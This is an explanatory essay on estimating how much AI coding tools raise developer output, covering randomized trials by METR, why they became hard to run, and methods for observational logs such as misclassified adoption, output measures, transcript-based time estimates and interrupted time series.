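# Estimating AI's causal effect on development work from observational logs

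## What AI uplift is and why trials of it have become hard to run

AI uplift is the amount people produce with AI tools divided by the amount the same people would have produced over the same period without them. An uplift of 1.5 means 50% more output, an uplift of 1 means no difference, and anything below 1 means the tools reduced output. The word comes from AI policy, where researchers call an experiment that measures this effect a "human uplift study". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call that name a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, because not all of these studies find a gain.

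Suppose an AI lab gives its engineers a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs code largely on its own. A year later, each engineer merges 40% more code changes than before. Some of that rise may have come from other changes during the year. The lab may have hired stronger engineers, bought more computing power, dropped a slow approval step or started a project that needs many small code changes. The agent could also have caused more than a 40% rise, if the work got harder in the meantime. The size of the agent's effect matters outside the lab too, because better AI arrives sooner when AI speeds up the engineers who build it.

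### Two outputs for every developer

Statisticians set up this problem with potential outcomes. Y_i(1) is developer i's output over some period with AI, and Y_i(0) is their output over the same period without it. The developer's uplift is Y_i(1) / Y_i(0), and a group's uplift is the sum of its members' Y_i(1) divided by the sum of their Y_i(0). Only one of the two outputs happens for each developer, so there is no record of the other, which is called the counterfactual.

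Here are four invented developers, with output in merged code changes per month.

| Developer | Y(0), without AI | Y(1), with AI | Uses AI? | Output in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 26 | Yes | 26 |
| Ben | 16 | 19 | Yes | 19 |
| Chloe | 10 | 11 | No | 10 |
| Dan | 8 | 8 | No | 8 |

An analyst has only the last two columns. The two users average 22.5 changes and the two non-users average 9, so the users look 2.5 times as productive. Yet AI raised Ana and Ben's joint output from 36 to 45, an uplift of 1.25. The rest of the gap is skill: without AI they would still have averaged 18 against 9. In general,

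mean Y(1) of users / mean Y(0) of non-users = (mean Y(1) of users / mean Y(0) of users) × (mean Y(0) of users / mean Y(0) of non-users)

which in the example is 2.5 = 1.25 × 2. The factor of 1.25 is the uplift among users. The factor of 2 is selection bias, the difference that would have separated the groups with no AI in sight. Both factors contain the users' Y(0), so the log alone cannot separate them.

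Skill is a confounder, meaning it affects both who adopts AI and how much they produce. Confounders can also make AI look worse than it is. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, gives the example of a developer who saves the hardest tasks for the strongest model. Hard tasks take longer and reviewers accept them less often, so the strongest model looks weak on almost any measure.

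### Four quantities that share one name

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, including whose output, which tool, compared with what, and over what period. In the table, the choice of people changes the uplift, which is 1.25 for the two users and 1.19 for all four developers (64 changes against 54). But most confusion about AI uplift comes from the tool, the comparison and the work that the study includes.

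The definition above compares access to AI with no AI, but "no AI" can mean different things. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running them, and found that what the control group could use varied widely, from basic internet search to human specialists. One expert pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. A lab also has to decide whether Y(0) means that Ana loses her agent while her colleagues keep theirs, or that the whole lab works without AI. The two differ if Ana builds on tools that her colleagues wrote with AI, because she then benefits from AI even on the days she works without it. A lab that wants to know how fast it would move without AI needs the whole-lab version, which is much harder to estimate.

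The newest model against the last one is a different and usually smaller step. In the pilot that METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gave participants eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. They assigned each participant at random to Fable 5 or to the older Opus 4.6, both models from the company Anthropic. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 runs reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. That number multiplies whatever Opus 4.6 was already worth:

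uplift of Fable 5 over no AI = (uplift of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6) × (uplift of Opus 4.6 over no AI)

The pilot has no information about the last factor, so nobody should quote the 1.8 as the uplift from AI.

Hua also compared a newer model with older ones, but on real projects, and found almost no difference. When a US export directive cut off Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of their proposed code changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. This result conflicts less with METR's pilot than it seems to, because a better model had very little room to raise that share. The developers were already merging about 93% of their proposals before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample that Hua examined, 95% of the proposals had been merged by their own authors.

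The effect on AI-assisted tasks is what people estimate when they read through transcripts of AI sessions and judge how long each task would have taken by hand. It is almost always larger than the effect on all work. Say that a share s of a developer's time without AI goes to tasks that AI can help with, and that AI makes those tasks k times as fast. The uplift on everything the developer does is then

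1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.4 and k = 3, the uplift is 1.36, and even an infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 1.67. Developers also give AI the tasks it does best, so k does not apply to the rest of their work. They do some tasks only because AI makes them quick. If they would never have spent ten hours writing a script themselves, using AI to write it did not save them ten hours.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides firm-level evidence of the effect on all work. It uses 300 million work events from 718 companies to compare firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Coding productivity rose with both kinds of tool, but the gains did not fully pass through to the firms' software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, where reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes went back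 for revision. A lab that measured only coding would therefore overstate its overall gain.

### What randomization buys

If a coin flip decides who gets AI, regardless of what Ana would have preferred, the AI and no-AI groups have the same Y(0) on average, and the selection factor that was 2 in the table becomes 1 on average. The analyst does not have to measure confounders such as skill, motivation or difficulty, or even think of them. Every method that works from ordinary records, by contrast, needs an argument that the list of confounders leaves out nothing important.

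Random assignment gives the correct answer on average over all possible draws, but a trial is a single draw. There are six ways to give AI to two of the four developers. If the draw picks Ana and Ben, the comparison gives 2.5 again; if it picks Chloe and Dan, it gives 0.53, and AI appears to nearly halve output. Over all six draws, the AI group averages 16 changes and the no-AI group 13.5, which gives the correct ratio of 1.19. Including more developers makes large errors less likely. Randomizing tasks instead of people also helps, because each developer then works both with and without AI, so Ana's skill affects both averages.

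A randomized trial also requires the no-AI group to avoid AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group can seldom get the drug. Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect the result. Providers sometimes update a model in the middle of a study without notice. Most importantly, people have to agree to be assigned at random and then keep to their assignment.

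### METR's first trial, early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR with tools from February to June 2025. The tools are long out of date, but the design is still worth knowing in detail, partly because the follow-up trial reused it.

The team recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". Developers could use any AI tool or none on the "AI allowed" tasks, so the trial estimated the effect of having access to AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's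 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported the time they spent. The researchers used screen recordings to check compliance and found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

The outcome was the change in completion time,

S = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time with AI disallowed) − 1

For a fixed set of tasks, S converts into an uplift of 1 / (1 + S). The raw ratio of times gave an S of +34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. A regression that corrected for this lowered S to +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. An S of +19% is an uplift of 0.84, which means AI made these developers slower.

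The developers did not notice this. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking what it wrote. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

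Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing the result. The developers knew their projects intimately, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which made this about as hard a setting as early-2025 tools could have faced. With 16 people, the confidence interval only just excludes zero. A finding about measurement has held up better than the main result. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the forecast size of the task, when they could use AI. Counting lines in the logs would therefore have suggested a large gain, even though the tasks took longer. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before randomizing them. Earlier field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company had counted pull requests, the proposals to merge a change into a project, and AI can raise that count just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

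### The second trial, and how it broke down

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team no longer trusted the data. The trial used the same design as the first, with tasks listed before they were randomized. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, and METR paid them $50 an hour.

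| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The apparent rise from 0.84 to 1.22 within a year (first two rows) is uncertain because both later intervals include zero and the ten returning developers are the ones who were still willing to work without AI. METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

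Much of the difficulty came from developers refusing to take part. A growing share said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. Such refusals can skew the result even when the random assignment is sound. If Ana and Ben, who gain the most from AI among the four invented developers, declined to take part, a perfectly run trial on Chloe and Dan would find an uplift of 1.06 (19 changes against 18), compared with 1.19 for all four.

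Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were also holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. These are the tasks on which AI makes the most difference, and a trial cannot measure that difference if developers never submit them.

Other developers submitted tasks but left them unfinished when the coin toss ruled out using AI. One developer completed none of their no-AI tasks. This problem is smaller in extent but more serious, because it happens after the coin toss and so undoes the balance the toss created between the two groups of tasks. If developers abandon the no-AI tasks that take longest, the ones they finish will be quicker on average, making AI look less useful than it is.

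Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks take. Developers often turn to another task while an agent runs, and several told METR that they could no longer say how long each task had taken. If someone runs two agents side by side for three hours and logs three hours against each task, the data show six hours of work instead of three, which hides the whole gain from working in parallel. Some developers also said that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or wrote more tests and documentation, so their hours with and without agents were not spent on comparable work.

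METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It added that the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, and that cutting pay from $150 to $50 had probably driven some people away. I think METR is right about the direction of the error only if the missing tasks are ones that AI speeds up a lot, and the main evidence for that is the developers' own accounts.

 

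In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the public data to explore how large the error might be. The speed-up was 6% over the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% for other tasks, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Reanalysis cannot recover tasks that nobody submitted, so TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the sample. This raised the overall figure to about 20%, which TFD presents as an illustration. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks missing, and TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large contrast.

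### What can replace a no-AI group

METR listed six ways forward. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Randomizing whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing, would stop them from picking tasks, but it would increase refusals and make the estimates noisier. Fixed tasks set by the researchers would also remove the choice of task, but they would be less realistic. METR also proposed better questionnaires, though its first trial shows how far developers can misjudge their own speed. It also suggested further tests of what AI agents can do unaided, which would provide only indirect evidence about uplift.

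The later pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 also used fixed tasks, and every participant had AI. Such trials don't require anyone to give up AI, but they therefore can't measure its effect compared with working without it.

METR's remaining proposal was to use observational data, the records that developers leave during ordinary work, from counts of code changes to full transcripts of AI sessions. Developers don't have to agree to random assignment, and the data includes the heaviest users of AI, whom the second trial was losing. Paskov and colleagues report a related suggestion from one of their experts, that companies releasing a tool in phases could work with academics to learn from the staggered timing. Such a rollout comes close to an experiment if the order is set by capacity or geography rather than by users' enthusiasm.

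Observational logs lack random assignment, so selection bias returns. For people who use AI, the logs supply Y(1), their outcome with it. Analysts have to estimate Y(0), their outcome without it, from other data, such as the same team's output before the tool arrived, the output of teams that adopted it later, or a weighted average of the output of teams that never did. Every method that follows estimates this missing Y(0) in a different way, and each is only as credible as the reasons for believing its substitute.

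## What development logs record and what they leave out

Before estimating a missing Y(0), an analyst needs to know when each developer started using AI and how much they produced before and after. The table of four invented developers listed AI use and output without error. A real company has the date it bought Ana a licence, a record of when her editor contacted a server, and a list of code changes with her name on them, and the analyst has to infer her AI use and output from these records.

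### Who uses AI, and since when

Licence dates are easy to get, but they can be earlier or later than a developer's first use of AI. Ana may leave her licence unused for three months, or she may already have spent three months using a personal account. Telemetry, the usage data that a tool sends back to its maker, records when developers actually use AI, but it covers only that maker's tools. It also leaves out developers' effort. For example, a common telemetry measure is the share of AI suggestions that developers accept, which doesn't include the time they spend evaluating them. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers spent 22% of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14% writing new code.

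Researchers without access to telemetry look for traces that agents leave in public code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, and checked their detectors by labelling 495 results by hand. Most of the traces are in commits, the saved code changes that make up a project's history.

| Trace | Example | Correct among checked results, April 2026 | What it misses |
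|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands | 100% | Agents that work under a developer's name |
| A signature in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 90.5% | Commits that lose their signature on merging |
| A suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | 86.8% | Developers who leave the suffix out |
| A configuration file for the agent | CLAUDE.md | 92.0% | Developers who never add the file to the project |

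The percentages describe commits wrongly attributed to AI, some of which came from human programmers named Claude. Missed AI use is a much bigger problem. In the October 2025 data, a search for the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, finds 28,154 commits. Including signatures in commit messages raises the total to 850,157. Even this total is a minimum, because an unknown number of AI-assisted commits carry no trace. Configuration files for GitHub Copilot appeared in 92,276 projects, but Copilot left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

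A project can have an agent's configuration file without anyone using the agent. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude file, 63.6% also had a commit signed by Claude. The share that used Claude is probably higher, since developers can use it without its signature appearing in their commits.

Searching pull requests instead of commits finds a different set of adopters. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a census of pull requests by Li and colleagues. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 traceable commits, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Squash merging partly explains the difference, because it combines all the commits in a pull request into one and the agent's name disappears. The mix of work also differs between the two records, even for a single agent. New features made up 45% of the classifiable pull requests by an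 agent named Devin but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

Researchers can also look for AI in the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises AI-written Python functions. It applies the classifier to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. This method needs no signature, but it can't detect AI use when a developer asks AI to find a bug and then types the fix by hand.

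### What hidden and misdated adoption does to an estimate

Many observational studies compare the change in adopters' output with the change in non-adopters' output over the same period. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, worked out what happens when some of the labels are wrong. If the two labelled groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, the comparison gives

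estimate = (share of labelled adopters who use AI × AI's effect on them) − (share of labelled non-adopters who use AI × AI's effect on them)

Unrecorded AI use can reverse the sign of an estimated effect as well as shrink it. Suppose 90% of labelled adopters and 40% of labelled non-adopters use AI, and it adds 10 merged changes a month for each user. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of 9 − 4 = 5, half the true effect. An analyst who knew both shares could divide 5 by 0.9 − 0.4 to recover the 10. But if the users labelled as non-adopters are enthusiasts who gain 25 changes a month, the estimate is 9 − 10 = −1, and AI appears to reduce output even though every user gains.

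The formula also assumes that the labelled groups were already following the same trend. Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, show that this assumption can fail for the labelled groups even when it holds for the true adopters and non-adopters. Denteh and Kédagni recommend reporting a range of effects for a plausible range of error rates. If two sources, such as telemetry and a staff survey, label the same population with different error rates, their disagreements can narrow the range.

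Wrong adoption dates distort the estimate in a similar way. Suppose a team merges 20 changes a month without AI and 26 with it, an uplift of 1.3, and an analyst compares the six months before the recorded adoption date with the six months after. If the recorded date is three months late, the "before" average rises to 23 and the estimated uplift is 1.13. If it is three months early, the "after" average falls to 23 and the estimated uplift is 1.15.

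Dating adoption by the first visible trace can push the estimate up, because people leave more traces when they are busy. Khosravani and Mockus followed four established projects around their first use of the OpenHands agent. Together, the projects had 66 commits in the month before, 387 in the month after, and 171, 148, 39 and 7 in the next four months. This looks more like a burst of work that happened to include an agent than a lasting speed-up, although gaps in the newest data may exaggerate the fall. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, guard against this problem by comparing each adopter with developers who were about as active on the adoption date. They date adoption by combining Microsoft's internal telemetry with public traces of other companies' agents.

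Some projects adopt an AI agent so early that their logs contain little or no earlier work to compare against. Of the 28 OpenHands projects whose dates Khosravani and Mockus could check, 19 started using the agent within 30 days of being created.

### What counts as output

Developers bundle lines of code into commits, commits into pull requests, and pull requests into releases, the packaged versions that users install. The estimated effect of AI can depend on which of these a study counts. Demirer and colleagues estimate that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

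Lines of code are the easiest measure to inflate, since AI tends to write more of them. In a small sample from the same projects, Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits. One AI commit added 143,802 lines, enough to dominate the mean.

The number of commits depends on how often a developer saves changes to the repository. Replit, a coding service with a built-in agent, commits generated code automatically, so a developer who switches to it will appear more productive on the first day. Splitting the same work into smaller pull requests also raises the pull request count.

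Releases are closer to what users receive, but they are infrequent and often follow a fixed schedule. They also suit AI labs poorly, because much of the code there runs an experiment once and never ships. Measuring task time avoids counting outputs, but it is useful only if the finished work is comparable, and some developers in METR's second trial said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

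None of these measures includes the quality of the code. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimates that when repositories with no earlier AI tool adopted coding agents, commits rose by 36%, lines added by 77% and a score for how hard the code is to follow by 35%. In repositories that already used an AI code editor, commits and lines hardly changed, but the difficulty score still rose by 43%. Developers will need more time to modify that code later, and a log that stops a few months after adoption won't show that extra time. Agents don't always lower quality, though. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, while OpenHands did worse than the humans.

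### When AI changes the tasks

People also use AI to do different work, which is harder to correct for than wordy code. A note on task substitution by METR (2026) separates three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much AI speeds up the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much AI increases the value of their work, allowing for the change in tasks.

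Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the mathematics behind the note. Let t0 be the time one task of a given type takes without AI and t1 the time it takes with AI. Let x0 be the number of such tasks people did before AI and x1 the number they do now. Adding up over all types of task,

uplift on old tasks = sum of (t0 × x0) / sum of (t1 × x0)

uplift on new tasks = sum of (t0 × x1) / sum of (t1 × x1)

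In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 8/6 = 1.33. Her new day's work would take 12 hours without it, an uplift of 12/8 = 1.5. If the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), it has risen from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41. An analyst counting her pull requests would report an uplift of 2.

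The three figures move further apart as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the figures become 1.67, 2.24 and 3, and the number of pull requests rises fivefold.

Uplift in value lies between the other two if people divide their time to produce the most value and if doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much. The first condition is doubtful for people who misjudge how AI affects their work, as the developers in METR's first trial did. METR accepts that the order could reverse in practice.

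Estimates of uplift on new tasks are least accurate for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. For example, a dashboard might take 20 hours to build by hand and half an hour with AI, but the researcher who built it would have spent an hour on it at most. The calculated saving is 19.5 hours, but the researcher is better off by only about half an hour. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its authors started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. He had built almost none before, which the paper takes as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the effort they would previously have taken.

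In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Some of this work was useful, such as tests and documentation, and some was merely nice to have. Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when the company adopted Claude Code, which Anthropic presents as rough support for the 50% productivity gain that staff reported. This support is weak because extra low-value work would raise both the number of pull requests and the reported gain.

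### When AI use becomes a target

Logs become less reliable when managers reward the activity they record. Amazon set a target of having more than 80% of its developers use AI every week, and a leaderboard called "Kirorank" scored staff on their activity in the company's coding tool. Fortune (2026) reported that employees ran the tool on trivial tasks to raise their counts of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. Amazon then withdrew the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* reports that by late October 2026 the company's engineering guidelines warned against treating token use as a sign of value.

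A quota like this makes people who barely use AI look like adopters, which lowers the first share in Denteh and Kédagni's formula. It also breaks the link between how much people use AI and how much it helps them. Managers who push for AI use often push for more output at the same time, so the pressure to use AI becomes a confounder. Budgets can distort usage in the other direction. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T have started to cap staff use, and a cap lowers token counts even if developers need AI as much as before.

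Output targets cause similar problems. Amazon expects most teams to triple the speed at which they release software, and at least 25 teams to increase output tenfold, according to an internal document described by People Matters. A team can triple its releases without doing more work by splitting what it used to ship every three weeks into weekly releases. Amazon's replacement for token counts, "normalized deployments", is meant to count only useful AI-generated code. This is an improvement, but the number would still rise if AI wrote exactly the code that engineers would otherwise have written by hand.

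### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Transcripts of AI sessions are far more detailed than counts because they include the developer's requests and the AI's responses. In February 2026, METR published a trial of using transcripts to estimate uplift. A researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January, excluding any with confidential information.

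The language model GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions while keeping the code changes in full. A second model, GPT-5, then sorted the requests into successes and failures and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful part by hand. It was instructed to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

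To measure the time that people actually spent, the researcher divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several sessions. Someone who typed at 9:02 and 9:07 in one session and at 9:08 and 9:31 in another would have spent 20 minutes. If the judge put the finished work at 80 minutes, then

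time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI = 80 / 20 = 4

The windows can miss real work. If someone reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing, that time isn't counted, so the factor is too high.

The researcher compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members had estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one had estimated eight more from only the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the logarithms of the two sets had a correlation of 0.83. The correlation shows that the judge's estimates separate long tasks from short ones. But doubling all of them would not change the correlation, and in most of the 34 cases the judge's estimate was longer than the human's.

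The best estimates of the factors ranged from 2.1 for the lowest person to 11.6 for the highest, or from about 1.5 to 13 once the researcher allowed for variation between days. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. That person also used Claude Code for 11.3 hours on an average active day. Multiplying those hours by 11.6 gives about 130 hours of an experienced engineer's work per day, which is hard to believe.

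The researcher calls these factors "soft upper bounds" on uplift, and most of the known errors inflate them. The judge tends to score a session as a success when someone quits without complaining, and it can count the same job twice if the person restarts it in a new session. METR's staff are also faster at their own specialities than a generic engineer. When several of them estimated their own speed-up at the end of a day, every answer was lower than the judge's best estimate.

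Low-value work inflates the factors further. Of the eight pull requests that one person labelled, 3.5 were work they would not have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of that person's estimated no-AI time. Counting that work as worthless would cut a factor of 4 to about 2.1. The factors are not a strict upper bound on total uplift, because the transcripts cover only Claude Code. Someone who gains more from AI on other work could have a total uplift above their factor, though the researcher thought this unlikely for METR's staff.

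### Why half a day at four times the speed can mean 2.5 or 1.6

To show how a factor for coding dilutes over a whole day, the researcher imagines someone who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, so the day's uplift is

(16 + 4) / 8 = 2.5

Now suppose instead that the even split describes a day without AI. With AI, the four hours of coding shrink to one and the meetings still take four, giving

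8 / (1 + 4) = 1.6

Both calculations start from a day that is half coding. The first uses a day with AI, so it gives the uplift on new tasks. The same work done by hand would be 80% coding (16 hours out of 20). The second uses a day without AI, so it gives the uplift on old tasks. In the previous section's formula, 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k), s is always the share of time that coding takes without AI. With k = 4, the formula gives the first result when s = 0.8 and the second when s = 0.5.

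If the person spends half the day coding both before and after getting AI, then 1.6 and 2.5 are the two ends of METR's range. With the same square-root value function as before, the uplift in value is 2. An analyst with transcripts from a single month can't tell where in that range the true uplift falls. The analyst also needs records of how people spent their time before AI.

Using time shares from before AI doesn't remove every problem. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated in 2025 that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found people using Claude for tasks that made up 11% of work before AI, and estimated from transcripts that it cut the time those tasks took by 80%. METR suspects that this is too high, because the saving applies only to the requests people bring to Claude. If Claude makes translating one paragraph five times faster, the translator's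 other work in the same task category may not speed up as much.

### Asking people about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately about speed and value. For speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would take without AI. Its questions about value included how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them.

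The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. On one value question, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR was surprised that speed and value were not further apart. If someone spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, their speed uplift is already 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website has little value.

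These are still opinions. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the sample drew heavily on METR's own contacts. METR's staff, who know best how wrong developers were in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could look at the work in two of these cases, and concluded that both respondents had overstated their gains. The survey is more useful for the gap it found between speed and value than for the level of either. METR suggests that labs running such surveys ask about value and prioritize managers or productivity researchers over individual staff as respondents.

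### Fields worth logging

A lab that wants to estimate uplift later should start recording these now, ideally from before its next tool arrives:

- the dates on which each person gets access to a tool, first uses it and stops using it, with the model version
- AI involvement in each commit, in a form that survives squash merging
- active human time and the number of agents running, for every AI tool including chatbots
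- time spent on work without AI, including review and meetings
- the type of each task and an estimate of its size from before work starts
- whether the person would have done the task without AI, and how much of their own time they would have given it
- review time, later bug fixes and reversals for each change
- the start and end dates of every usage target, output target and spending cap

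## Interrupted time series

When a company gives all its developers a tool on the same day, there is no group without the tool to compare them against. An interrupted time series compares them with their own past instead. The analyst fits a trend to output from before the tool arrived and extends it past the arrival date to stand in for the missing Y(0). The estimated effect is the gap between this projection and the actual output.

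A before-and-after comparison assumes that, without AI, output would have stayed at its old average, which makes little sense for young projects. Khosravani and Mockus counted 270 commits in ten projects before the projects adopted OpenHands and 1,841 afterwards, a ratio of 6.82, but some of the projects had six or fewer commits before adoption. They present the ratio as a description, not as an estimate of the tool's effect.

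Cho (2026) explains in *Let Time Tell* that the projection works only if the tool does not affect output before it arrives, and if output would have kept following its earlier pattern without the tool. No data can confirm the second assumption, because it concerns what output would have been had the tool not arrived.

### Segmented regression

The standard model fits one straight line before the tool arrives and another afterwards:

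Y_t = b0 + b1 t + b2 D_t + b3 (t − T0) D_t + e_t

Y_t is output in week t, and T0 is the week the tool arrives. D_t is 0 before T0 and 1 from T0 onwards, and e_t is random variation. The coefficients mean:

- b0: output in week 0, according to the fitted line
- b1: the weekly rise in output before the tool
- b2: the jump in output when the tool arrives, measured from the projection
- b3: the change in the weekly rise after the tool arrives

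The projection without the tool is b0 + b1 t, so the uplift in week t is Y_t / (b0 + b1 t).

Suppose a team merges 10 code changes in week 0, and its output rises by 0.1 a week. The team adopts the tool in week 30, when output jumps to 16 and then starts rising by 0.2 a week. The old trend would have reached 13 in week 30, so b2 is 3. The weekly rise goes from 0.1 to 0.2, so b3 is 0.1. In week 40, the old trend would have reached 14 and output is 18, an uplift of 18/14 = 1.29.

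Output averages 11.45 over weeks 0 to 29 and 17 over weeks 30 to 40, so the plain before-and-after ratio is 1.48. The projection for weeks 30 to 40 averages 13.5, which gives an uplift of 1.26. The before-and-after ratio is higher because it includes growth that was already under way, which the tool did not cause.

The last term of the equation has to count weeks from T0. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) originally printed this term as b3 t D_t, and a corrigendum (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) replaced it with the version above. In the original version, b2 is the gap between the two lines in week 0, not week 30. The team's two lines happen to meet at 10 in week 0, so b2 would be 0, and a reader who took it for the jump in week 30 would wrongly conclude that output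 never jumped.

### How much rests on the assumed trend

An exponential curve is also a reasonable baseline. If it passes through 10 in week 0 and 13 in week 30, as the straight line does, it stays within 0.1 changes a week of the line between those weeks. Ordinary weekly variation would hide so small a difference, but the two projections diverge after week 30.

| Week | Actual output | Projection, straight line | Uplift | Projection, exponential | Uplift |
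|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 13 | 1.23 | 13 | 1.23 |
| 40 | 18 | 14 | 1.29 | 14.2 | 1.27 |
| 104 | 30.8 | 20.4 | 1.51 | 24.8 | 1.24 |

At week ten, the choice between a straight-line and an exponential trend hardly matters. But by week 104, the straight line implies that the tool has become far more useful since it arrived, while the exponential implies almost no change.

A segmented regression calculates its confidence interval as if the chosen trend shape were correct, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the shape. Cho proposes Gaussian process regression, which allows for all the reasonably smooth curves that fit the baseline and widens the interval as they diverge. Analysts can also fit several shapes and report how much the estimates differ, as *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) recommends. Neither approach makes a distant projection accurate. Cho regards estimates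 for short periods after the intervention as more credible, because other causes of change have had less time to appear.

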